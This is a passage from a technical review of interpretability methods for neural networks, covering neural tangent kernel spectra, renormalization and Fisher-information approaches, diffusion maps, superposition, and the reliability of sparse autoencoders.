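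Low-level symbols have no such threshold. Their probabilities change smoothly with the noise, which explains how some of them can survive after the class changes. A simpler model in which each class is a separate cluster of points also produces a sudden change of class, but Sclocchi and colleagues show that it cannot reproduce how low-level parts survive.

The evidence from photographs is less decisive than the calculation. Noise erases fine patterns in an image before broad ones because broad patterns have more variance. The early layers of a classifier respond to colour and brightness as well as small parts, so some of their similarity at high noise could come from a preserved colour scheme rather than reused paws and ears. The sudden drop in the output scores is harder to explain this way.

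*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) treats the transition as established and uses the same sequence of noise levels to look for a "basic level" of categories, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "spaniel".

In hierarchical data, changing a high-level symbol can change everything generated from it, so the parts that change together should form larger groups near the transition. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) derived this for the random hierarchy model and found such correlated changes in both text and images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the image measurements, which used 344 starting images and 128 regenerated versions of each. At about 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time, changes in one part of an image were correlated with changes across the entire image.

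## Ranking directions by their effect on learning and output, from 2018

Researchers can calculate how strongly a network's output depends on each weight even when they don't know which details of the data the network should ignore. The derivatives of an output with respect to all the weights form its gradient, and several methods rank directions by comparing gradients instead of activations.

For a network with one output f(x) and weights W₁, W₂, …, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients:

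K(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ).

The kernel is large and positive if the weight changes that raise the output for x also raise it for x′. In a linear model f(x) = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, the gradient is the input itself, so K(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, and ranking its eigenvectors amounts to PCA without centring. In a deeper network the gradient also depends on the weights, so the kernel reflects how the network processes its inputs.

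### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

Suppose training minimizes half the squared error over inputs x_α with targets y_α. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves each weight by −η times the derivative of the loss. If the step is small, the output at x changes by

Δf(x) = −η Σ_α K(x, x_α)[f(x_α) − y_α].

For the training inputs, this turns the list of errors e into (1 − ηK)e. If K stays fixed, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step. With ηλ = 0.5, less than 0.1% of that part is left after ten steps. With ηλ = 0.001, 99% is left after ten steps and half after about 700. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the data, with one number per input, rather than a direction in a layer's activations.

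Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, as *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) recounts. The kernel then depends only on the architecture and the inputs. If two networks with the same architecture train on the same photographs, one to separate dogs from cats and the other to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, they have the same kernel and the same ranking of patterns. A fixed kernel therefore cannot show which features a network acquired for its task.

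In networks of practical size, training changes the kernel. Its eigenvectors can rotate, a pattern that was slow to learn can become fast, and the simple formula for the error no longer holds. Researchers can still compute the kernel from the final weights, which gives the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). With a fixed kernel, and outputs that start at zero, training ends at

f(x) = Σ_α,β K(x, x_α) K⁻¹(x_α, x_β) y_β.

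In some experiments, inserting the eNTK into this formula approximates the trained network well, although nobody knows in general when it will.

### Known features in the trained kernel

If the formula works and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the top eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network computes its output. Jennifer Lin tested whether these eigenvectors match known features in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025).

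One test used a toy model of superposition, which learns to reproduce its 50 inputs after passing them through a narrower layer. Each input is a separate feature, and the loss weights the i-th feature by its importance, 0.8^i. In every version, the eNTK's spectrum dropped sharply after the 50th eigenvalue. Another drop separated the features that the model could reconstruct from those it could not. When Lin weighted the kernel by importance as in the loss, the top eigenvectors matched mainly the important features. With a weaker weighting, they matched nearly all 50 features one to one.

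This result is less impressive than it looks because the number 50 was built into the calculation. The model has one output per feature, and the kernel compares outputs. The strength of the weighting is also a free choice, and identifying the best value requires knowing the features.

Modular addition is a harder test, because the features are not outputs. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to add two numbers, a and b, and report the remainder after division by 29. The network reached perfect accuracy on its training examples early, but its accuracy on new examples jumped from zero to 100% only after about 90 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking. Earlier work had established that the trained network uses waves such as cos(2πka/29). A sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies k give 28 wave patterns for each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

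The spectrum had two sharp drops, each at the end of a group of 56 eigenvalues. The first group scored 27.5 out of 28 for matching the waves in a, and also matched the waves in b. The second group scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b and also matched those in a − b. Random directions scored about 1.8.

Lin located these features with a layerwise kernel, which sums the products of derivatives over the weights of a single layer. The first group came from the first layer and was present before training began, while the second appeared when the network grokked. The first layer's kernel is zero unless two examples share the same a or the same b, and this regularity alone produces waves. A sharp drop in the spectrum can therefore come from the data format and architecture alone, so it helps to compute the spectrum at the start of training too.

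Even here, the eigenvectors did not match the waves individually, because the eigenvalues within a group were almost equal, which leaves the eigenvectors free to rotate among themselves. Lin then separated the frequencies by sorting directions according to how smoothly they varied with a and b, but this required knowing what kind of pattern to look for.

A small transformer trained on the same task uses only a few frequencies, which depend on its random starting weights. In a run with two frequencies, and so four relevant patterns, the top five eigenvectors of each layer's kernel scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. In another run, which had reached only 67% accuracy on new examples, they scored between 4.4 and 5.5 out of 8. Sharp drops did not appear consistently across runs, so the top eigenvectors can contain the right features without a gap marking where they end.

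### A test on a language model

The 2026 conference version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* adds a test on Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model from Google. Lin computed the top eigenvectors of the eNTK on excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared them with grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. The score was the probability that a random excerpt with the property ranks above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each property, Lin compared the best eNTK direction with the best direction from PCA on the activations, using the same budget for both methods.

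Over three repeat samples of excerpts, the eNTK did better than PCA in 36 of 41 comparisons. Its scores ranged from 0.76 to nearly 1, and it beat PCA by at most 0.09 and trailed it by at most 0.02. For one eigenvector from layer 16, each of the 20 highest-ranking excerpts continued with a verb in its base form, as in "They want to" followed by "play".

This is a modest but fairly consistent improvement over PCA. The choice of properties may have helped, because gradients of the output carry information about the next word, while activations also hold information for later use. Because the scores are correlations, they don't show that the model relies on these patterns.

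Lin also derives a formula relating the kernel to PCA. For each weight matrix in a transformer, the layerwise kernel is the product of two factors. One is the inner product of the activations that enter the matrix, and the other describes how strongly the transformer's outputs depend on the matrix's output. For the final matrix, the second factor is the same for all inputs, so the kernel has the same eigenvectors as PCA without centring.

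The kernel can therefore share PCA's main weakness. In the earlier example, a layer has activations *a* and *b* with variances 100 and 0.01, and the output is 0*a* + 20*b*. The kernel for the output weights is *aa*′ + *bb*′, so *a* ranks first although the output ignores it. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the weights changed, and increasing the weight on *a* from zero would change it a lot. A high rank means that the network could quickly learn to use a pattern, whether or not it already does.

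### A cutoff set by the amount of data

With a fixed kernel, the amount of training data determines a cutoff even when the spectrum has no gap. This cutoff is usually calculated for Gaussian process regression, which uses the prediction formula above but adds a constant σ², called the ridge, to the diagonal of the kernel matrix to allow for noise in the targets. Very wide networks behave like this kind of regression, with a kernel that depends on the training method.

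Let y_k be the part of the target along the k-th eigenfunction of the kernel, which researchers call a mode. With a large ridge and n training examples, the average prediction for that part is

f_k = y_k λ_k / (λ_k + σ²/n).

Modes with eigenvalues far above σ²/n are learned almost completely, and those far below it hardly at all. With a ridge of σ² = 1, n = 1,000 examples and eigenvalues λ_k = k⁻², the threshold is 0.001. The eigenvalues fall to that level at k = √1,000, so about 31 modes are learnable. The prediction includes 91% of the 10th mode, 51% of the 31st and 9% of the 100th.

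Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, worked out what happens to the learnable modes when one removes the others. They start with the smallest eigenvalues and average over the possible values of a few modes at a time. If the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables over the data, the remaining modes obey the same equations as before, with an effective ridge of

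σ² + (sum of the removed eigenvalues).

In the example, the eigenvalues beyond the 31st add up to about 0.03, so the ridge rises from 1 to 1.03 and the threshold barely changes.

The correction matters much more when there is no noise and the ridge is zero. Removing all the modes beyond the k-th then adds about 1/k to the ridge, so the threshold is 1/(nk). Setting this equal to k⁻² gives k = n, or about 1,000 learnable modes from 1,000 examples, whereas the simple formula implies that any number of examples is enough to learn every mode. With the correction, if the squared target coefficients also fall as k⁻², the error shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for a fixed ridge. Howard and colleagues present this part as a heuristic because it uses their approximation at the edge of the range where it is valid.

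The Gaussian assumption can also fail. If the removed modes depend on the ones that remain, a single ridge value no longer accounts for them. The effective ridge then varies from input to input, so the model fits some inputs more closely than others.

This is an unusually clear case of coarse-graining because the calculation gives both the cutoff and the effect of the discarded modes on the retained modes. The cutoff describes what a fixed-kernel model can learn from a given amount of data, but not which of the learnable modes matter for a particular output.

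### Small departures from a fixed kernel

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) extended the calculation to networks that depart slightly from the infinite-width limit. The researchers added a term of strength U that involves the fourth power of the error and can represent either finite width or a change in the loss. They also added a rescaling step, which Howard and colleagues had left out. After removing the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, they stretch the numbering of the remaining modes to fill the original range. They can then classify U as relevant if it grows or irrelevant if it shrinks.

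In physics, a coupling usually grows as a single power of the scale factor. U does not, because its term links every mode to every other, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues could only find bounds on the power. If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1.2) and the squared target coefficients as k^(−2.2), the power lies between 1.4 and 2.4. Halving the number of modes then multiplies the effect of U by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3, so U is relevant.

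However, the removal stops at the learnability threshold. With more data, more modes are learnable and fewer can be removed, so U cannot grow as much. With a large enough dataset, networks with different values of U should therefore all approach the fixed-kernel predictions.

In simulations with power-law spectra, this theory predicted the error in each mode more accurately than the fixed-kernel formula did. The remaining discrepancies were mostly near the threshold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also calculated how to adjust the ridge and U so that a system with 500 examples would match the average errors of one with 1,000 in the modes they share, and the simulations matched the calculation. But the theory assumes U is small, so it doesn't cover networks whose kernels change drastically in training.

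### Fisher information and unresolved parameters

The same gradients can rank directions in weight space instead of patterns over the inputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives, with one row per input and one column per weight. The kernel matrix JJᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ, which has one row and one column per weight.

If a model predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance 1, JᵀJ is also the Fisher information for those inputs. In general, for a model that assigns probability p to an outcome and has parameters θ, the Fisher information matrix is

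I_ij = average of (∂ log p/∂θᵢ)(∂ log p/∂θⱼ).

Fisher information measures how quickly the predicted probabilities change with the parameters. If a parameter has Fisher information I per observation, n observations can distinguish values that differ by roughly 1/√(nI). With 10,000 observations, we can determine a parameter with I = 1 to within about 0.01. We can determine one with I = 0.000001 only to within about 10, so if its plausible values lie between −1 and 1, the data provide almost no information about it. Researchers call well-determined directions in parameter space stiff and poorly determined ones sloppy.

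In *Bayesian Renormalization* (2023), Berman, Klinger and Stapleton use this resolution as the scale for coarse-graining. In Bayesian inference, each new observation narrows the range of plausible parameter values. Their method reverses this by discarding observations, which widens the range, and drops parameters that the remaining data can no longer resolve. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) describes the result as a series of increasingly diffuse distributions over the parameters.

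The method does not require spatial order, so it is easier to apply to a network than schemes that group neighbouring spins. It also agrees with ordinary renormalization where both apply. *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) used Fisher information to show that physical models that differ only in irrelevant directions quickly become indistinguishable at larger scales, while information about relevant directions remains.

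Berman, Klinger and Stapleton demonstrated the idea on a simple autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They removed the parameters with the least Fisher information first and concluded that the method ordered the parameters by importance.

Later pruning experiments make this ranking look less reliable. In *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026), Berman, Fu and colleagues set weights to zero in a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, each trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10. In three of the four combinations, removing the weights with the least Fisher information hurt performance more than removing the smallest weights. The difference was largest for the transformer.

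Fisher information measures the effect of a small change in a weight, but pruning moves the weight all the way to zero. Berman, Fu and colleagues therefore multiply the square root of the Fisher information by the size of the weight:

d = √I |θ|.

A weight of 0.001 with I = 100 has d = 0.01, while a weight of 0.5 with I = 1 has d = 0.5. Ranking by Fisher information alone would remove the second weight first, although removing it changes the model about 50 times as much as removing the first. In all four tests, d outperformed both weight size and Fisher information used alone. More exact versions, which recalculate the Fisher information as the weight approaches zero, often made almost no difference.

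The criterion can also change the conclusion about a network. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks trained with settings that did or did not lead to grokking. The networks that grokked were easier to prune by weight size, but not by Fisher information.

All these pruning tests rank single weights, but sloppy directions are usually combinations of weights. If a model's output depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, each parameter appears important on its own, yet raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount has no effect. Detecting this requires the full Fisher matrix, not just its diagonal. The tests are therefore good evidence about which individual weights to delete, but they hardly test whether unresolved directions can be discarded.

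### From a kernel to groups of inputs

A kernel can also serve to sort inputs into groups, with a scale that comes from time rather than from the size of eigenvalues. Coifman and Lafon's diffusion maps do this by imagining a walker that jumps at random from one input to another, preferring similar ones:

1. Start with a table of similarities Kᵢⱼ, none of them negative.
2. Divide each row by its sum, so that Mᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ / Σₗ Kᵢₗ is the probability of jumping from input i to input j.
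3. Find the eigenvalues of M. The largest is always 1.
4. Convert each of the other positive eigenvalues λ into a timescale, t = −1/ln λ.

An optional correction before the second step reduces the influence of densely sampled regions, so the groups depend less on how many examples of each kind the researcher collected.

Suppose the inputs form two equal groups, and the walker leaves its current group with probability 0.005 at each step. The second eigenvalue is then 1 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.99, with a timescale of about 99 steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 has a timescale of only 1.4 steps, which is typical of movement within a group. If the eigenvalues are instead 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.4, the finite timescales are about 99, 49, 1.4 and 1.1 steps. The gap between the third and fourth eigenvalues suggests three groups that the walker rarely leaves.

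Greenspan and colleagues list the eigenvectors of the NTK among the possible scales for interpreting networks. In 2026, a post on the personal blog *Fruit of Preterition* proposed applying diffusion maps to the eNTK. The PCCA+ algorithm would then use the slow eigenvectors to give each input a degree of membership in each group, such as 0.8 in one and 0.2 in another. The same procedure could group weights instead of inputs.

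The post reports no experiments, so this proposal is untested. A weight may work with one set of weights on images of a 3 and with another on images of an 8, in which case averaging over all images would blur the two sets together. If this blurring is the problem, grouping the images first and recomputing the kernel within each group should produce clearer groups of weights.

The random walk is an added assumption, because a trained network has no process that jumps between inputs. The eNTK can also have negative values, which can't be used as probabilities. A value is negative when a weight change that raises the output for one input lowers it for the other. One of the post's suggestions is to use absolute values, which would treat such opposed inputs as similar.

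### Cost and spectra without gaps

For a model with 270 million weights, the gradient of one output for one input takes about 1 gigabyte at four bytes per number, while a layer's representation takes a few kilobytes. A language model also has an output for every token in its vocabulary. With 1,000 inputs and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the full kernel would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Lin avoided storing the kernel for Gemma by using the Lanczos method, which approximates the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel.

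The full Fisher matrix is no easier to handle. Even for the vision transformer in the pruning tests, which has about 540,000 weights, the matrix would have roughly 290 billion entries, so Berman, Fu and colleagues kept only the diagonal.

More computing power would not help if the spectrum has no gap. Suppose a random walk has eigenvalues of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and so on. The timescales are about 99, 49, 33 and 24 steps, and no point in the list marks a natural number of groups. *Fruit of Preterition* describes the lack of a gap as a useful warning that a coarse description would be unreliable. But the missing gaps in some of Lin's transformers show that a smooth spectrum doesn't rule out identifiable features.

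The ridge calculation still gives a cutoff in such cases. The eigenvalues k⁻² have no gap after the first few, but with 1,000 examples and a ridge of 1, the threshold is near the 31st mode. With 4,000 examples and the same kernel, it moves to the 63rd. This cutoff therefore depends on the size of the dataset rather than on a boundary between features.

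## More features than dimensions: superposition and sparse autoencoders, from 2022

PCA never finds more directions than a representation has coordinates, and dimension estimates are usually far below the number of coordinates. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, proposed looking for more directions than coordinates. A layer with 4,096 coordinates might represent tens of thousands of properties of the input, each with its own direction, so the directions would have to overlap. This is called superposition, and in *Toy Models of Superposition* the team produced it in networks small enough to draw.

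A 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Among 28,000 random directions, probably no pair has a cosine beyond ±0.1. If the limit is ±0.2, the same is true of about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions.

Properties whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If a later layer reads a property by taking the inner product of the representation with that property's direction, k other properties present with strength 1 add a random error of about √k/64. The error is 0.11 when 50 are present, which is easy to tolerate, but it grows to 1, as large as the signal, when 4,096 are present. Superposition is therefore useful only if most properties are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues think this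 is realistic; few tokens, for instance, refer to Martin Luther King.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All this assumes that properties correspond to directions in the first place. The linear representation hypothesis says that a representation h is a sum of independently understandable parts,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where Wᵢ is the fixed direction for property i and xᵢ is how strongly the property is present. The properties themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from properties to activations has to be linear.

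The best-known evidence that networks represent properties as directions comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Another argument is that directions are convenient, since a later layer can pick one out with a single matrix multiplication. However, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) points to circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, which need more than one dimension, and to "onion-like" ones in small recurrent networks. Some researchers therefore defend only the weaker claim that some properties have directions and others don't.

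It is also unclear what counts as a property. "Cat" and "car" seem to qualify, but "cat plus car" seems like a mixture. Elhage and colleagues settle on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

### Five properties in two dimensions

The inputs to the toy model are lists of n numbers, which stand for the strengths of n properties. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore it:

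h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for property i. Training minimizes the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of the property.

With five properties and two hidden units, the number of properties the model represents depends on their sparsity. When every property is always present, the model represents the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and drops the other three, much as PCA would. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Without the ReLU, the model never represents more properties than it has dimensions.

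An example with a single hidden unit shows why the ReLU matters. Let h = x₁ − x₂, and let the outputs be ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. Sharing the unit causes errors only when both properties are present. If each is present with probability p and they matter equally, the expected loss from sharing is p²/3. Devoting the unit to x₁ and always guessing the average for x₂ gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its loss is about nine times smaller. Elhage and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a range of importances and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundary, and that their trained models also switched abruptly.

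When properties are correlated, the model tends to give them perpendicular directions. If there are too few dimensions for that, it places them side by side, and with fewer still, it merges them into their principal component. PCA therefore suits common, correlated properties, while superposition suits rare, independent ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeats the experiment with equally important properties and describes an intermediate regime in which the directions already overlap but some properties are still not represented.

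These experiments show that networks can use superposition. But Elhage and colleagues supplied rare properties and trained the model to restore all of them, so the results don't establish that language models use it too. The researchers call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a language model does use superposition, each representation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns a representation x with d coordinates into n latent activations, where n is usually much larger than d:

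z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).

The decoder rebuilds the representation from them:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, favours explanations that use few latents. Suppose the latents' directions form a pentagon and the representation is 0.8 times one of them. The same vector equals 1.29 times the sum of that direction's two neighbours. Both descriptions are exact, so they differ only in their penalties, which are 0.8λ and 2.59λ, and training favours the description with one latent. Designers usually fix the directions at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty simply by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

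The penalty also makes every activation too small. For a lone latent with true strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues instead use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latent activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

The user has to choose the layer, the text, the dictionary size n, the value of λ or k, and how long to train. The loss does not include the network's output, so the method can miss weak but important directions, as PCA can. Unlike PCA, it has no unique solution that training is sure to find.

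### From 512 units to 16 million latents

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary, they broke down 512 units into more than 4,000 latents that were easier to interpret.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had compared the method with PCA and other alternatives a few weeks earlier in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), using Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. To score each latent, a language model read texts that activated it, wrote a description, and used the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

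On average, latents scored well above principal components, random directions and single coordinates in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost vanished in the last layer. Individual scores were modest. The first five latents on the list for one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored 0.19 had a plausible description, "legal terms and court case references".

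In a second test, Cunningham and colleagues changed the activations while the model completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced the values of selected latents with those from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the other sentence. To get equally close, they needed to change fewer latents than principal components, and the representation changed less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. This test is better evidence than the descriptions because it measures the model's output, but it covers only one task.

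Gao and colleagues then trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a large autoencoder can stop activating altogether. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Together, these changes cut the share of inactive latents to 7%.

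When the team substituted the autoencoder's reconstruction for GPT-4's real activations, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well.

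The reconstruction error fell as a power law with dictionary size, but adding a constant improved the fit considerably, which suggests that some error would remain at any size. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly by giving each its own latent, without revealing any structure. Low error is therefore not enough to show that the latents are features of the model itself.

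### Different seeds, different latents

If a network has a definite list of directions, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize the average cosine, first using the encoder weights and then the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each matching. In Pythia-160M, which has width 768, the cosine between random directions is typically 0.04, so such matches don't happen by accident.

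Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of them, and with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared latents had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of its description, but its cosine similarity to the latent paired with it in a second autoencoder was only about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

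Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, had found more than 90% agreement. A much larger study confirms that the training rule explains part of the difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared other types on the same layer. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to its own is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do.

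| Type (16,384 latents) | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training helps only up to a point. The unstable share of TopK latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

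Gerasimov and colleagues also offer the most developed defence of the method. Unstable latents activated less than half as often as stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their rarer activation, still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents tended to mention fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

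The unstable latents may also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose three latents point 120 degrees apart in a plane. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives a set that covers the plane equally well, but the highest cosine similarity between latents in the two sets is 0.5, so none of them match. In an artificial dataset with 80 unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a plane, autoencoders reliably recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the leading directions spanned by one run's unstable latents fitted those of other runs well.

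This makes it plausible that much of the disagreement is about axes within a shared region. But the region is large, since the effective rank of the unstable latents' directions was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's width, or roughly 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions. We therefore learn little about what a latent means from knowing that it lies in this region. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

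Others have tried to remove the instability, for example by tying directions to examples in the data or by imposing an order on the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and started a brief training run from those. The resulting dictionary was much more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance, but the method requires training several autoencoders first.

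### What the reconstruction leaves out

Engels and colleagues studied the error x − x̂, which they call dark matter. They ran about 247,000 representations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B through publicly available autoencoders, then fitted linear formulas to predict the error and its squared length from the original representation. The formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error itself.

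Missing latents would explain some of this. If the dictionary has no latent for a direction that is either absent from a representation or present at a typical strength, we can tell from the representation whether the direction is present, and so predict the error. A larger dictionary should reduce this error, and the predictable part did shrink as dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active latents was fixed, although it fell slightly in some other layers.

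The unpredictable part also seems to differ in kind from the predictable part. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A better search for latent activations reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. The differences between the two parts are modest, but they are consistent with the constant term in the GPT-4 study and suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't remove the error.

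One criticism of sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors has weakened. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Engels and colleagues recount that the gap disappeared in later work that replaced the random changes with changes in the direction from one real representation to another. Random directions were a poor comparison because a network is less sensitive to them.

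### Latents from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test of learned features should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. Some randomized versions used the weights from before training, and others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token.

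Llama 3.1 70B described each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then judged whether highlighted tokens fitted the description. Scores for the trained and randomized versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too.

The structure may come from the text itself. If token vectors are already sums of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz, which changes the directions but keeps z, the short list of active properties. The latents from randomized networks fit this explanation, since they tended to respond to single words, such as "small", "tasks" or "Stark", which are easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents also had accurate descriptions. A measure of how widely a latent's activations were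 spread over tokens distinguished trained networks from randomized ones, which the usual scores failed to do.

As Heap and colleagues note, the result is therefore a criticism of the scores rather than evidence that latents from trained models are meaningless. Bricken and colleagues had found, however, that scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smaller models. Autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones.

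Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and found that the descriptions again scored well for the random network, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. At least in this model, agreement between seeds shows a difference that the description scores don't.

### Random parts and rare properties

In the latest challenge, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

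These baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The gap in explained variance was larger, at 0.79 against 0.85.

In the milder version, a latent could still learn quite a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, while the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.02. The fully fixed versions are therefore a stricter test. A new method has to beat these baselines clearly before its scores are good evidence about the features it found.

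Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found three. When frequencies varied widely, as they appear to in language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

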